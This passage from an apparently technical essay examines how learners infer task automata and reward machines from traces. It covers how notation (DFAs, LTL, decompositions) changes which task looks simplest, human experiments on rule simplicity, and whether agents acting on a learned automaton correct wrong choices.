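The lean towards permissive tasks is large, but these numbers probably exaggerate it. The agent produces an unfinished trace at almost every step and reaches the goal much less often, so it has many more chances to expose a permissive error than a strict one. The gem figures also leave out the nine runs, out of 20, in which the learner ran out of time. The WaterWorld task shows that strict errors become common when there are many ways to succeed. Its balls keep moving and can overlap, so the agent meets the colours in many orders and combinations.

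If failures are scarce, a learner can generate some itself. Parac and colleagues take each path to success or failure in the current machine, delete steps from it in every possible way, and label the results with that machine. For the coffee task, the path "co" yields "c" and "o", which are exactly the failures that force the learned machine to require coffee. This protects requirements the current machine already contains, but the learner cannot discover a missing one this way. If the current machine no longer requires coffee, it will label "o" as a success.

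A stricter default can exclude unfamiliar events even when the data contains no failures. *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces* (2020) describes a learner that searches for a model with a given number of states and forbids every pair of consecutive transitions that never occurs in the recorded trace. Forbidding longer sequences would give a tighter model, but the method uses pairs to keep the search manageable. If "co" were the only recorded trace in the coffee task, this rule would exclude "cdo", but also the harmless detour "oco".

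## Does simplicity survive a change of notation?

Any measure of a task's simplicity depends on the notation used to describe the task, such as a table of states or a logical formula. The guarantees from learning theory hold for any notation that the engineer fixes in advance, so they don't ensure that two notations rank tasks in the same order. The rankings often differ, even for the coffee task.

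### What a missing arrow means

Engineers rarely draw every transition of a machine, and rely on a convention to fill the gaps. If a missing transition means "stay in the same state", as it does for ISA, then ignoring an event adds nothing to the description. Prohibiting an event adds nothing if a missing transition means "reject for good", because the failure sink and its arrows can be left out.

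Suppose a drawing has three states and two arrows, with c leading from the start to the coffee state and o leading from there to *done*. Under the "stay" convention, the drawing represents the copy of the designer's machine that ignores decorations. Under the "reject" convention, it represents a machine that accepts only "co". The table shows what three tasks need under each convention.

| Task | "Stay": states, arrows | "Reject": states, arrows |
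|---|---|---|
| deliver coffee, ignore decorations | 3, 2 | 3, 9 |
| designer's task | 4, 4 | 3, 7 |
| exactly "co" | 4, 9 | 3, 2 |

Counting arrows ranks the three tasks in opposite orders under the "stay" and "reject" conventions. Counting states favours the careless copy over the designer's machine under "stay", but all three tasks tie under "reject".

With the "reject" convention, the designer's machine is therefore among the fewest-state machines for the first coffee sample, but more machines now tie for the fewest states. The six transitions that no trace uses have four options each, and o from the start has three, so 3 × 4⁶ = 12,288 machines tie. Of these, 41 per cent accept "dco", the delivery after a broken decoration, compared with 63 per cent of the tied machines when the sink counts as a state.

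### Rewards on arrows or on states

The number of states also depends on whether a machine's outputs are attached to its transitions or its states. A Mealy machine, such as a reward machine, attaches them to transitions, while a Moore machine attaches them to states, just as a DFA labels each state accepting or rejecting.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives an example in which a trace has value 1 if it is any number of a's followed by a single b, and 0 otherwise. The Moore machine needs three states: one before the b, one just after it, and an absorbing "HALT" state for anything that follows. The reward machine needs only two, because it puts the value 1 on the transition for b.

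This difference can change which of two tasks counts as simpler. Suppose an agent on patrol receives a reward of 1 each time it completes a leg between the coffee square and the office. A reward machine needs two states, to record which place comes next. A Moore machine needs four, because it must also record whether the agent has just received a reward. A second task, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from the second coffee onwards, needs three states in either form. By state count, the patrol is therefore simpler than the second task as a reward machine but more complex as a Moore machine.

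### Automata and temporal formulas

The gaps between automata and linear temporal logic (LTL) are much larger. In LTL, Xφ means φ holds at the next step, Fφ means φ holds now or later, and φ U ψ means φ holds until ψ does.

Suppose the tenth event must be a visit to the coffee square. The formula X⁹c expresses this in ten symbols, nine X's and a c. A DFA needs 12 states, ten to count events and two to accept or reject.

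Suppose that the tenth event from the end must be a coffee visit. Since the trace could end after any event, a DFA's state has to record which of the last ten events were coffee visits. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the same condition on the nth event from the end takes 2ⁿ. The formula F(c ∧ X⁹¬X true), in which ¬X true means that there is no next step, expresses the ten-event condition in only 15 symbols.

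The length of the formula for a task also depends on whether the logic looks forward or backward in time. Pure-past temporal logic uses Y for "at the previous step" and O for "now or earlier", and evaluates the formula at the end of the trace. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) describes how to reverse a formula by replacing each operator with its past counterpart. In this logic, Y⁹c means that the coffee visit is tenth from the end, and the longer formula means that it is tenth from the start.

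| Requirement | DFA states | Future formula | Past formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenth event is c | 12 | 10 symbols | 15 symbols |
| tenth event from the end is c | 1,024 | 15 symbols | 10 symbols |
| number of c's is even | 2 | none exists | none exists |

The two logics can express the same properties of finite traces, but *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) notes that each can be exponentially more concise than the other.

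The last row of the table is a parity task. For example, an agent must leave a room with the lamp off, and each press of a switch turns the lamp on or off. LTL can express only counter-free automata, in which repeating a sequence of events never moves the machine round a cycle of two or more states. Repeated presses of the switch move the machine back and forth between two states, so LTL cannot express this task. *Specifying Robustness* (2013) outlines the proof that every counter-free DFA has an LTL formula. The engineer can avoid the problem by adding "the lamp is off" as an event.

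Some formulas grow doubly exponentially when we turn them into DFAs. Suppose an agent passes rooms that each display an n-bit code, then reaches a door with its own code, and succeeds if the door's code matches one seen earlier. A formula can express this by requiring that some room's code agree with the door's code on every bit. Its length grows in proportion to n if we count repeated parts once. The DFA needs a different state for each set of codes that could have appeared, so it has at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is over four billion for five-bit codes.

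*Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives a doubly exponential upper bound for all formulas, so the growth can't be much worse than this. Such growth also seems to be rare in practice. Nondeterministic automata, which may have several next states for one symbol, have a better worst case than DFAs, but *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) cites tests in which the smallest DFAs tended to be orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic automata that the available tools built.

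Researchers know less about the opposite translation, from automaton to formula. For infinite traces, *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) proves that a counter-free deterministic automaton has an equivalent formula whose length is at most triply exponential in the automaton's size, but the best known lower bound is linear.

### Complexity in the conditions

A symbolic automaton labels its arrows with logical conditions, called guards, instead of single symbols. A machine for "press the button when lamp 1 is on" needs two states, and so does one for "press the button when an even number of the ten lamps are on". The first guard mentions only one lamp, while the second, written as a list of alternatives, has 512 entries that each mention all ten. The number of states doesn't reflect this difference.

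*On the Complexity of Symbolic Finite-State Automata* (2020) and *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) measure size by three numbers: the number of states, the largest number of arrows leaving any state, and the size of the largest guard. An engineer can often reduce one by increasing another, for example by replacing an arrow that has a complicated guard with several arrows that have simpler guards. A learner that uses all three numbers needs a rule for how much each one counts.

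ISA's cap, κ, on the number of edges from one state to another limits this kind of complexity, but it also affects how many states a task needs. Suppose the task is to deliver either coffee or tea, ignoring failures. With κ = 2, two edges can lead to the same middle state, so the automaton needs three states. With κ = 1, it needs a fourth, because coffee and tea require separate middle states even though the agent does the same thing after collecting either.

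A richer language for guards can save many more states. *FORM* (2025) discusses a task that begins with visiting all the yellow checkpoints. If the agent may visit k checkpoints in any order, an ordinary automaton needs a state for each set of checkpoints already visited, or 2ᵏ states in total. *FORM* uses first-order logic, which can refer to all yellow checkpoints without naming each one.

### One task as several small machines

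Niklas Lauffer and colleagues, in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, represent a task as several DFAs that must all accept a trace. In one example, an agent has to see one colour before another and, independently, a third colour before a fourth. A single DFA for this task has nine states. If seeing the later colour too early has no effect, a separate DFA for each ordering needs only three states. Each further ordering then adds three states to the decomposition but triples the size of the single DFA.

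A change of notation can greatly change a task's prior probability. Lauffer and colleagues adapt the description-length code from DISS. Their formula gives the nine-state DFA a size of about 84 and the pair of three-state DFAs about 29. Under the DISS prior, the same task is therefore about 10²⁴ times as probable when written as a pair.

Decompositions also complicate the idea of a smallest hypothesis. Lauffer and colleagues compare them machine by machine, so a pair of three-state DFAs is neither smaller nor larger than a two-state DFA paired with a four-state one. They look for all the consistent decompositions for which no other consistent decomposition is smaller.

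This changes which hypotheses are candidates in the coffee task. "Visit the coffee square and the office in either order" fits the first sample, but a single DFA for it needs four states, so a fewest-state learner would return a three-state machine instead. As a decomposition, the task needs only a pair of two-state machines, one for each place. A three-state machine with a trivial one-state machine is neither smaller nor larger than this pair, so both are candidates.

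When Lauffer and colleagues used decompositions in DISS, the learned machines captured the demonstrated task exactly, whereas the single DFA from the original experiment had allowed a sequence of tiles that the task forbids. Both versions took about the same time and needed about the same number of conjectured examples. This is good evidence that notation can determine whether a learner finds the right task, but it comes from one gridworld whose task was already a conjunction of simple rules.

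### Learners that look for short formulas

Other learners search for the smallest formula instead of the smallest automaton. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) use a SAT solver to look for a consistent LTL formula of size 1, then 2, and so on. They prefer small formulas because people generally find them easier to understand. Several formulas of the smallest size can fit the data, and their method has no rule for choosing among them.

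The result can differ greatly from a fewest-state machine. LTL formulas apply only to non-empty traces, so the first coffee sample reduces to "co" as a success and "c" and "o" as failures. The shortest consistent formula is Xo, which means "the second event is an office visit". It accepts "do" and rejects "cco". A DFA for this formula needs four states, so a fewest-state learner would not return it for this sample.

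Neider and Gavran allow an expert to restrict the syntax. Excluding X removes a bad answer but leaves another tie. The smallest size is then four, and the tied formulas include c ∧ Fo, "coffee first, then the office at some point", and ¬o ∧ Fo, "anything but the office first, then the office at some point".

The size of a formula also depends on how it is counted. Neider and Gavran count distinct subformulas, so a repeated part counts once. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, count every occurrence of a symbol. The formula (p U Gq) ∨ FGq, where G means "always from now on", has size 6 by the first count and 8 by the second. The formula p ∧ F(q ∧ Fr) has size 7 by both, so it is the less simple of the two by the first count and the simpler by the second.

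The designer's task is ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)), which has size 7 or 9 depending on how size is counted. The copy that ignores decorations is F(c ∧ Fo), which has size 5 either way. Learners that minimize formula size therefore choose the copy that ignores decorations, as the fewest-state learner does.

Switching to formulas doesn't avoid the computational difficulty either. Mascle and colleagues, who present the switch as one way around the hardness results for DFAs, show that finding a smallest formula is NP-complete for most combinations of operators. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, extend this result to more operators and to two other temporal logics.

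### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The usual reply to worries about notation is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s. Let K_U(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x in a universal programming language U, one that can express any computation. For any two such languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

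|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting this interpreter in front of any V program gives a U program that prints the same thing, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on x.

The theorem doesn't apply to DFA tables or LTL formulas because neither notation is universal, so the gap in size between a DFA with 2ⁿ states and a short LTL formula for the same task can grow without limit.

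Even between universal languages, description lengths can differ by a constant that is large compared with the description of a task automaton. An interpreter for John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, a language designed for very short programs, takes a little over 200 bits when written in the language itself. The code of Adriaans and Vitányi describes the designer's machine in 35.2 bits, and every machine with up to 15 states over three symbols in less than 200. With a constant of 200 bits, two languages could therefore rank all of these machines in opposite orders.

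We can easily build a code that favours one machine. To favour the designer's machine, we give it the one-bit codeword 0 and put a 1 in front of every other machine's old codeword. Its description shrinks from 35.2 bits to 1, and every other machine's description grows by one bit. Someone else could do the same for the copy that ignores decorations.

The theorem is more useful when there is plenty of data. If one trace in a hundred is a failed delivery after a broken decoration, treating these failures as exceptions takes about 0.08 bits per trace. A learner whose language gives the designer's machine a 200-bit disadvantage would need about 2,500 traces to overcome it, including about 25 broken decorations. With the code of Adriaans and Vitányi, two broken decorations in a sample of 100 traces were enough. Grünwald similarly warns that the theorem is little help with small samples.

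### Fitting the notation to the domain

Defenders of a specialised notation can accept that simplicity depends on notation and argue that this is useful, because a good notation gives the likely tasks short descriptions. An engineer who knows that most tasks in a building combine a goal with several prohibitions has good reason to use decompositions, which Lauffer and colleagues call a "useful inductive bias". Similarly, if the engineer knows that unfamiliar events are usually harmless, it makes sense to let a missing arrow mean "stay in the current state".

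The engineer then has to choose well, and experiments often make that look easier than it is. In the office experiments with ISA, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues excluded cycles and conditions made only of negated events. They explain that the smallest automata for their tasks satisfy both restrictions, which they could check because they knew the tasks. The patrol task needs a cycle, so a learner with the same settings could never find its automaton. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also describe an option that keeps only the events relevant to the task, but someone has to know which events those are.

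A fairer test would choose the notation using one set of tasks and measure how well the learner does on another. An engineer who is still unsure can also combine notations. If one extra bit at the start of each description indicates which of two notations follows, every task takes at most one bit more than in the notation that suits it better. This is a useful safeguard when one of the notations suits the task, but it also gives the learner more ways to describe a wrong task briefly. On the first coffee sample, for instance, "the second event is an office visit" would compete with the 1,458 three-state machines.

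## Do people and machines agree on which rules are simple?

A learner that prefers simple machines finds the designer's task only if designers tend to set tasks that are simple by the learner's own measure. This depends on what people mean when they set a task, which is easy to confuse with which rules they learn quickly or which rules they call simple. Most of the experiments, however, concern which rules people learn quickly.

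### Rules that people learn quickly

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested whether rules with longer formulas are harder to learn. The 215 participants saw drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in three or four two-valued features, such as size and shading. For each rule, they had 10 to 20 seconds to study every amoeba that belonged to a species and every one that did not. They then classified all of them from memory.

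Feldman measured each rule by its Boolean complexity, which is the number of times features appear in its shortest equivalent formula. Across 41 types of rule, accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled "examples" than when the larger group was. Together, the two effects explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Neither Boolean complexity nor the number of states can explain the second effect, because both stay the same when acceptance and rejection are swapped.

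The closest match between formula length and difficulty came from six rules that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had studied in 1961. Each divides eight objects with three features into two groups of four. Feldman gives their complexities as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the order of difficulty for people. But Feldman used heuristics to shorten the formulas, and Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that some of them could be shorter. If we call the features a, b and c, the third rule is equivalent to "neither a nor c, or c without b". This mentions features four times instead of six, so the rule ties with the second one, "a and b match", although people find the second easier.

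The number of states is a much worse match for how hard people find these six rules. Suppose an automaton reads the three features of an amoeba one after another. The rule that people find hardest accepts an even number of positive features, and an automaton needs only two states to check it. The easiest rule depends on a single feature. It needs two states if the automaton reads that feature last, and at least three otherwise. By state count, the rule people find hardest is therefore at least as simple as the one they find easiest.

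The comparison used amoebas rather than event sequences, so it may not carry over to tasks. In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published with the experiment, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond Boolean rules. Fass and Feldman (2002) extended it a little in *Categorization Under Complexity*, finding that description length also gave a good account of how people learn two-dimensional categories, including very irregular ones.

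### The operations behind a rule

Since the length of a formula depends on the notation, differences in how hard rules are to learn can reveal which operations people use. For example, if people find "red or square, but not both" harder to learn than "red or square", "exclusive or" is probably not one of their basic operations.

*A rational analysis of rule-based concept learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) modelled people as Bayesian learners whose prior comes from a grammar of logical rules. The model agreed well with people's judgements in several classic experiments, both on average and for individual participants. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) used the same approach to compare grammars.

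Their 1,596 online participants had to work out the meaning of an invented word, "wudsy". For each of 25 sets of one to five coloured shapes, a participant said which were wudsy and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. The 108 rules ranged from "circle" to "the same shape as another object which is blue". Participants gave the right answer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for guessing. For each grammar, the researchers fitted a Bayesian learner to the answers on one sequence of sets and used it to predict the answers on another. The table shows the results for the rules that need only Boolean logic.

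| Model | Variation in answers explained | Variation in rule difficulty explained |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 88% | 60% |
| "and", "or", "not" | 87% | 70% |
| "not both" as the only operation | 84% | 61% |
| all five operations, no preference for simple rules | 77% | 6% |
| similarity to earlier examples, no rules | 55% | 15% |

The comparison between the first and fourth rows is good evidence that people prefer simple rules, because without that preference the same grammar barely predicts which rules people find hard. The choice of operations matters less. "Not both" alone can express every Boolean rule, and a grammar with only this operation predicted the answers significantly worse than the one with all five. But the data showed no clear difference between the five-operation grammar and the one with "and", "or" and "not".

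Formula length also fails to predict some differences in how easily people learn rules. Participants learned "blue or green" more easily than "circle or blue", although the two rules have the same length. Rules seem easier to learn when both alternatives concern the same feature. A designer could reflect this by choosing a notation in which conditions such as "coffee or tea" are shorter than conditions that combine unrelated events.

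With all 108 rules included, the best grammar also had "there exists" and "for all", and explained 66 per cent of the variation in answers, against 58 per cent for the five Boolean operations alone. This favours notations based on first-order logic, such as *FORM*'s. Adding operations that range over properties, such as "there is a colour that every object has", made the predictions worse. Piantadosi and colleagues caution that they tested what comes naturally in this kind of learning, not what people can think. They also picked the rules by hand, so the selection does not show how often such rules occur in real life.

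### Remembering a sequence

Experiments on memory for sequences come closer to task automata because the order of events matters. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) tested whether people compress a series of high and low tones. The paper describes each series in a small language with two instructions, "same" and "change", which can be repeated and nested. Each instruction adds a fixed amount to a description's score, and repeating it adds a further amount for each decimal digit in the number of repetitions. The complexity of a series is the lowest score among its possible descriptions.

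In the first of five experiments, 28 people listened to ten series of 16 tones. They heard each series eight times and then pressed a key whenever a later repetition contained a wrong tone. The complexity of a series correlated at 0.98 with a score combining slow responses and missed errors. For the most complex series, people noticed 41 per cent of the errors.

Four of the series can be compared directly with state counts. They alternate two tones, A and B, in blocks of one, two, four or eight (ABAB…, AABB…, AAAABBBB… and eight As followed by eight Bs). A machine that produces one of these series needs one state for each tone in the repeating pattern, so the four machines have 2, 4, 8 and 16 states. In Planton and colleagues' language, all four series have a complexity of 6, and people did about equally well on them. Adding the length of the repeating pattern as a second predictor did not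 improve the predictions for the ten series.

If tasks work the same way, counting states greatly exaggerates the complexity of tasks that involve numbers. A person only has to change one number to turn "collect two coffees, then go to the office" into "collect eight coffees, then go to the office", but the number of states needed rises from four to ten. In the code of Adriaans and Vitányi, with three symbols, the machine's description grows from 35.2 bits to 116.1.

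People do not always find the shortest description, though. ABBAAB has a short description if one divides it into AB, BA and AB, but this separates the two adjacent Bs and the two adjacent As. Planton and colleagues got better predictions when they only allowed descriptions that keep runs of identical tones together, which raises the complexity of this series from 5 to 9. A learner that imitates people would therefore need to search for descriptions the way people do, as well as use the same description language.

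The effect of complexity also depends on the length of the series. After the researchers allowed for how surprising each wrong tone was, one extra unit of complexity worsened the score by 52 milliseconds for series of 16 tones, 24 for 12 tones and 11 for 8. For 6 tones the effect was close to zero, probably because people can remember six items without compressing them. The follow-up study *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* replicated the effect on detection and response times, but it doesn't change this limit for short series. A designer can remember the coffee task's two required events and one prohibition without compressing them, so these experiments give little reason to expect the task's description to be as short as possible.

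### What people call simple

In two of the experiments, Planton and colleagues also asked people to rate each series from "very simple" to "very complex". For the series of 16 tones, the ratings correlated with complexity at 0.94, so learning and judgement seemed to agree. Learning and judgement agreed less well in the second experiment, in which 20 people heard twelve series of 12 tones. The table gives the correlations of five measures with the difficulty of noticing errors and with the ratings.

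| Measure | Difficulty of noticing errors | Rated complexity |
|---|---|---|
| shortest description | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| shortest description that keeps runs together | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| amount of change within the series | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| unpredictability of neighbouring tones | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| number of symmetrical parts | −0.44 | −0.85 |

A short description that keeps runs together best predicted memory, while symmetry best predicted the ratings. Planton and colleagues warn that the experiment used few series, but suggest that people may lack full access to the code their memory uses. If so, asking designers which of two tasks is simpler would not show which one they would learn faster.

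A preference for symmetry would also be hard to express by counting states. To check whether a series of 12 tones reads the same backwards, a DFA needs at least 64 states, one for each possible sequence of the first six tones. No DFA can make this check for series of every length. Planton and colleagues mention earlier models that predicted people's judgements of randomness well by using automata with a stack, extra memory that lets them recognise such symmetries.

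Pacer and Lombrozo found in 2017 that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, rather than fewer causes in total. Two diseases can therefore seem like a simple explanation of a patient's symptoms if one disease causes the other.

### What people mean when they set a task

When people state a task, their words often fit more than one rule. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants to describe what the made-up word "wudsy" meant. Some were learning a rule that picks out the tallest object only if there is no tie, while others were learning one that allows ties. People in both groups wrote "tallest". Similarly, "bring coffee to the office" does not specify whether the delivery still counts if a decoration was broken first.

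Formal notation removes the ambiguity, but people make other mistakes with it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of how well people understand LTL. The study's three later rounds involved 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions concerned a panel of three lights, or a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight. The table shows how often the translations were wrong.

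| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". For example, an engineer who means that the agent never breaks a decoration, G¬d, might write ¬d, which only says that the first event is not a broken decoration. The agent could then fetch coffee and break one afterwards. A learner that prefers short formulas would tend to make the same mistake, because ¬d is shorter. Preferring the DFA with fewer states favours the intended rule, because "never d" needs two states, while "the first event is not d" needs three to distinguish the first event from later ones.

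Short formulas can be hard to read too. The formula for the designer's task, ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)), uses "until" twice, and in LTL "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud gave at least one translation that left this requirement out. Someone who reads the designer's formula that way would count an episode as a success even if the agent never delivers the coffee. An automaton shows that *has coffee* is not an accepting state, but Greenman and colleagues did not test whether people read automata more accurately than formulas.

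Some students also assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula says otherwise. This resembles the convention that a missing arrow means "stay in the same state", but it only weakly supports self-loops as a default because the students' assumption was about the lights, not about progress on a task.

People who know LTL have these difficulties too, including with finite traces. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tested three groups who already knew LTL on its finite-trace version, the one that suits episodes, and found that even experts made mistakes.

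Both surveys of LTL measure how well people translate a meaning that the researchers have already fixed. They don't show which tasks people would set on their own. Some of the questions were also unclear. For the sentence "Blue will turn on", the researchers in the 2022 study expected a formula that holds if the blue light is on now or later. Some students instead required the light to be off first, which is also a reasonable reading.

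Defenders of simplicity rules can argue that learning experiments are still relevant because a designer has to think of a task, remember it and explain it to others, so tasks that are hard to learn should be rare. This makes it plausible that the tasks people state are short in a language that suits people. It doesn't follow that those tasks need few states, as the hardest amoeba rule and the eight coffees show.

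A stated task can also be much simpler than the intended one. Someone who asks for coffee is unlikely to mention the decorations, because another person would know to avoid them. Even if people always stated tasks as simply as possible, a learner that relied on this would miss whatever they took for granted.

In the experiments described here, researchers did not ask people to compare automata or reward machines, and did not collect the tasks that people set for agents. To test the question directly, researchers could ask people to set tasks in their own words and then judge particular traces, including "dco", to show what they meant. They could then build the automaton for each task and check how often a simpler one fits the person's stated examples but not their later judgements.

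## Does acting on the automaton correct a wrong choice?

A learner that misses an unstated requirement may still discover it once an agent uses the automaton to choose actions. The agent goes where the automaton predicts a reward, so it soon tries a trace that the automaton wrongly accepts, but it has no reason to try one that the automaton wrongly rejects.

### While rewards keep arriving

Suppose the office is four steps from the coffee, with a decoration on the first step. The learner, JIRP, infers a new machine whenever a reward contradicts its current one, which here is the copy that ignores decorations. The agent picks one of its four actions at random one time in ten, so it takes its preferred action with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. Once trained, it follows the direct route in 73 per cent of episodes and receives no reward, so a contradiction occurs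 almost at once.

If a second coffee square replaces the decoration, a machine that sends unfamiliar events to a failure sink wrongly rejects "cco", so the agent walks around the square. To discover the mistake, the agent first has to step onto the square by chance, with probability 0.025. The machine is then in its sink, where it predicts no reward for any action. If the agent responds by picking all four actions equally often, it walks the remaining three steps to the office with probability 1/64, so it completes the direct route about once in 2,560 episodes. The odds improve if the agent wanders until the end of a long episode. Accidental moves also help. In the office experiments of Xu and colleagues, the robot could slip to either neighbouring square with probability 0.05, twice the probability of a particular exploratory step here.

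JIRP's convergence proof covers strict errors because exploration never stops. The guarantee no longer holds if an engineer turns off exploration after training or ends each episode as soon as the machine predicts failure.

*CEDAR* (2026), which learns automata for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, has a similar asymmetry in its stopping rule. The robot takes the shortest path to an accepting state. If it gets there without achieving the goal, the trace becomes a counterexample, and learning ends once an execution succeeds. An automaton that accepts one good route and wrongly rejects all the others would pass this test.

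A strict error often leads to nothing worse than a detour, but the agent discovers a permissive error about decorations by breaking one. It may have to break several before the error is corrected. Suppose JIRP prefers self-loops among machines of equal size, and "cdo" has just failed. The learner can keep two states by making d lead from the coffee state back to the start, as if the accident had spilled the coffee. The agent now avoids decorations only while it carries coffee. If it then breaks one on the way to the coffee, "dco" fails too, and in every two-state machine that still fits, d leads from the start to the coffee state. Breaking a decoration now has the same effect in the machine as getting coffee, so if a decoration is closer than the coffee, the agent breaks it on purpose and walks to the office. The learner adds a third state only when "do" fails.

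That run breaks three decorations if the learner reacts to every contradiction, and could break many more if it collects contradictions in batches, as Xu and colleagues did. Training in a simulator avoids real damage, but it can correct the automaton only if the simulated rewards already reflect broken decorations, which means somebody must have thought of them beforehand. Live rewards are therefore a good argument for the fewest-state rule when failures do little harm, but not when even one is unacceptable.

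### When the data are fixed

If the learner has only a fixed set of episodes or demonstrations, it never gets new data that could contradict its automaton. The agent looks for the accepted trace that is easiest to carry out, so wrongly accepting a trace changes the agent's behaviour when that trace is easier than every trace that really completes the task.

With the copy that ignores decorations, this happens when a decoration is on the shortest route. Many of the other machines that fit the first coffee sample are worse, because they give the agent a reason to make a detour to break a decoration. In equal thirds of the 1,458 three-state machines, d leads from the start state back to itself, to the coffee state or to the accepting state. Breaking a decoration therefore completes the task in 486 of them and replaces fetching the coffee in another 486.

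A machine that accepts only "co" keeps the agent to the sequence in the data, which is safe but may be useless in another building. If the agent can reach the coffee only by crossing the office square, every delivery starts with "o", so the machine never predicts a reward.

Strictness doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour either. The learner that counts accepted traces can return a machine in which the task is complete before the agent moves, and an agent trained on it can stand still. Live rewards would expose this mistake in the first episode, but nothing exposes it when the data is fixed.

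No published experiment appears to compare how agents behave when trained on a fewest-state machine and on a language-minimal one, with both machines inferred from the same data. The closest comparison involves agents that consider several candidate tasks at once.

### Acting on several candidates at once

In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) had a robot set a table with eight objects, three of which had to be placed in a fixed order. Bayesian learning from 30 demonstrations left 25 possible temporal formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable.

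One version of the robot obeyed the most probable formula. Another minimised regret. It scored each way of setting the table by adding the probabilities of the formulas satisfied and subtracting those of the formulas violated. Two more versions dropped the least probable formulas, up to a total probability of 10 or 30 per cent, and scored the rest in the same way. The table of results gives the outcomes of 20,000 simulated runs for each version.

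| Rule | Formulas used | Automaton states | Runs that broke a rule | Different orders tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most probable formula | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| drop up to 10 per cent | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| drop up to 30 per cent | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the ordering rules, and the robot broke that rule about half the time, as if it placed two of the dishes without regard to order. On the physical robot, this version failed in 8 of 20 runs, and the other versions failed in none. Adding two more formulas removed almost all the violations.

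Caution had drawbacks, though. The minimum-regret robot used fewer than a third of the 6,720 valid orders, and its automaton had about 16 times as many states as the one for the single formula. An engineer who chose minimum regret would have to give up having a small automaton to check by eye.

This is good evidence against acting on a single best guess, but it comes from one task. It also doesn't test the fewest-state rule, because the learner's prior favoured longer formulas.

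We can apply minimum regret to the coffee task by giving the 1,458 machines equal probability. A trace then scores 1 if every machine accepts it and −1 if none do.

| Trace | Machines that accept it | Score | Designer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "co" | 1,458 | 1.00 | success |
| "oco" | 1,053 | 0.44 | success |
| "dco" | 918 | 0.26 | failure |
| "cco" | 648 | −0.11 | success |
| "cdo" | 648 | −0.11 | failure |

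None of these machines handles decorations correctly, but an agent that follows their combined scores takes the clean route if there is one. It avoids a second coffee square as strongly as a decoration, because the sample contains equally little evidence about both. When "co" is unattainable, the scores still rank "oco" above "dco", whereas a machine that accepts only "co" rejects both and can't rank them. But if "dco" is the only possible delivery, the agent crosses the decoration because "dco" has a positive score, unless the engineer gives wrong acceptances more weight than wrong rejections.

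The candidates also need to have some successes in common. In one of the PUnS examples, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 conflict with a third whose probability is 0.8. An agent that maximizes the number of formulas it satisfies will follow the two improbable ones, while an agent that minimizes regret will follow the third. Weighting all machines equally can cause the same error, since many improbable machines can together outweigh a probable one.

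Recent work by Parac and colleagues addresses a different uncertainty, in which noisy sensors leave the agent unsure which events have happened. They give the agent a probability for each state of one learned reward machine. This doesn't help if the machine has no state for a broken decoration.

### Asking before acting

A cautious agent never learns which of its precautions are unnecessary, but a person can tell it. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, the robot performs the task in the way whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50 per cent, and the user says whether the result is acceptable. Each of 27 people gave two demonstrations and judged three such performances. Afterwards, every robot set the table correctly in its tests. The true formula was the most probable one for 14 of the 21 people who taught one task, and for 2 of the 6 who taught another, in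 which some objects were optional.

In simulations, learners that asked questions got closer to the truth than learners that received extra demonstrations instead, although both were about equally confident. The repeated demonstrations may have strengthened the case for rules that the task didn't contain.

However, a robot that asks by acting can do as much harm as one that learns by trial and error. In the table above for the coffee task, the most uncertain traces are "cco" and "cdo", so the robot might break a decoration to find out whether that is allowed. It can avoid this by asking in words.

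In the L\*LM experiments, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues put such questions to a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, and its answers helped DISS find the true DFA. The learner could ask up to 32 questions per round, and the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer.

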